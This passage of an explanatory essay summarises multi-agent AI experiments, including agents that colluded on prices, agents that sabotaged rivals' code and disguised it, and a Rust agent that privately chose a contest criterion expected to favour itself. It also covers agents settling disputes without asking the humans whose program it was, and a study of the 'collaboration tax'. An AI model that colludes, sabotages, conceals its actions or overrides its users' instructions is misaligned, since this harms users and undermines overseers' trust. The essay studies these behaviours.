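Shared habits can also make rivals behave like a coalition. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. The same tendency hurt the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting against a cooperative partner but all do badly if everyone defects. They settled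 on one strategy and all defected at the same time.

### Three languages for one program

The agents building the game shared a goal, but in another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model orders that they could not all carry out. Each copy had to rewrite the server side of the same application in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

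These orders create competing incentives because one agent's success undoes another's. The agents soon noticed something was reversing their work. With every model, they assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage their rivals and protect their own versions. Their methods grew more aggressive over time, and some agents disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

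- Force means that one agent shut the others out.
- Passivity means that all but one of the agents gave up.
- A truce means that all three agreed on a solution, by standing down or in some other way.
- The remaining runs never reached a settlement.

Of the 120 Mythos 5 runs, 98% ended in a truce, and only two or three ended by force, in passivity or without a settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the results. Conflicts between Opus 4.8 or Mythos agents mostly ended within two hours.

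Many of the truces began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in notes left with the code, undid what they had done to one another's work and asked for a human to step in. Misunderstanding therefore caused part of the escalation. Repeating the experiment with agents that know one another's orders from the start would show how large that part was. The conflict would remain, since the program would still need one language.

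The 98% also overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it measures only the final outcome. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster and are not always better at coordinating.

The figure also can't be used to predict how often agents will fight or make peace in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the researchers created the contradiction, gave the agents unusually broad permissions and tested only Claude models. But Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment.

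In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson (2026) suggests that training can make agents overeager, so that small errors in their instructions cause surprising conflicts. Training agents to cooperate could reduce these conflicts, but Anderson warns that agents that readily defer to a group may also abandon their own task when they should not.

### A contest with a convenient criterion

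In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest in which each would write its own version and the one whose version performed best would take over the program. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded and gave up the tasks their users had set.

In its private reasoning, the Rust agent proposed an "objective, verifiable criterion" and expected Rust to win. It called the plan "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be shopping for a favourable measure.

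The choice of criterion can decide such a contest before anyone writes a line of code. Suppose the three versions would get these made-up scores out of 10:

| | Speed | Ease of maintenance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Go | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| TypeScript | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

Rust wins on speed, TypeScript on ease of maintenance, and Go on the average of the two. All three criteria are objective because the agents could measure them and agree on the result. An agent that knows the likely scores can therefore propose an honest test and still pick the winner by choosing the criterion. The contest would be fairer if the agents had to agree on the criterion before they knew which language each would represent.

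*The Agents Called a Truce* treats the loss of two users' instructions as the failure. But if the program can use only one language, any solution will disappoint two of the three users. The more serious problem is that the agents made the choice themselves. The users might have cared most about maintenance, or about using a language their staff already knew, but they had no chance to say so during the contest. If the agents stop and ask a human, all three tasks stay unfinished for a while, but the people whose program it is get to decide.

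The contest was still much better than sabotage, and a private remark about self-interest doesn't prove bad faith, since people also propose rules that happen to suit them. Anthropic describes only one such example in detail, so it is unclear how often the agent that suggested the criterion won.

Writing agents could do the same. Suppose three agents have users who want different endings for the lighthouse story. A contest is a sensible way to choose, but the agent backing the drowning might propose that the most shocking ending should win. A judge could apply that criterion perfectly and still choose an ending readers would not want.

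### What coordination costs without a conflict

Agents can lose a lot by working together even when they have the same goal and no quarrel. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this loss with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. One agent gets the whole puzzle, or two copies of the model get half of the information each and exchange messages until they have an answer. The tax is the difference between the two scores:

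tax = score of one agent with everything − score of two agents with half each

On average, pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent. This is close to the loss among Khatua and Zhu's coding pairs, though the tasks and scoring were very different.

A low score could also mean that the halves were hard to combine, even for a single agent. To check this, Sun and colleagues gave one agent both halves in the same form that a pair would receive them. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column averages the relative losses of the individual models and tasks, so it differs slightly from a loss calculated from the other columns.

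| | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each | Loss for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial puzzles, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational puzzles, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint puzzles, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

On spatial puzzles, having to combine the halves lowered a single agent's performance by only 0.049, while splitting them between two agents lowered it by another 0.273. This second drop accounts for 85% of the tax on spatial puzzles, 86% on relational ones and 80% on constraint puzzles. The agents could mostly do the reasoning alone, but did much worse when they had to do it together.

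Sun and colleagues trace the failures to four things that agents neglected to do:

1. Base each claim on information that one of them actually had.
2. Ask the partner for missing facts.
3. Write down the combined picture before proposing an answer.
4. Work through the partner's answer again before accepting it.

In one maze, a DeepSeek V4 Pro pair agreed on a first move and then ended the conversation without planning the rest of the route. Adding an instruction for each of the four steps recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the tax. These instructions raised the average score by 0.079 in the main analysis but by only 0.037 in a separate comparison of conversation lengths, so the benefit may be smaller than the main analysis suggests.

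Working in pairs hurt the performance of stronger models less. On constraint puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or of DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than one. A strong model can also partly make up for a weak partner. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932 and two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352, while mixed pairs scored 0.706 or 0.756, depending on which model started. Both mixed scores are above 0.642, the midpoint of the two same-model scores.

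Anthropic's groups did much worse when the facts they shared pointed to the wrong answer. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The evidence they all had favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models managed 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents either did not bring up the facts that only individual agents knew or gave them too little weight.

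These losses may explain why an agent would keep to its own files. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview could build separate parts of a game and avoid most of the losses from combining ideas. Agents can't solve the puzzles in *The Collaboration Tax* separately, because neither half contains the answer. A story is somewhere in between. Agents can write separate chapters, but whoever writes the keeper's escape in chapter nine has to know from chapter two that she can't swim.

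The four instructions might help with this kind of problem. A writer can name the draft a fact comes from, ask a co-author about the keeper's past and list what is settled before proposing an ending. Sun and colleagues think the steps should also work on tasks without a single right answer, but they tested only puzzles. The last step would be the hardest to adapt, because a co-author can check whether an ending fits the earlier chapters but can't calculate whether it is moving.
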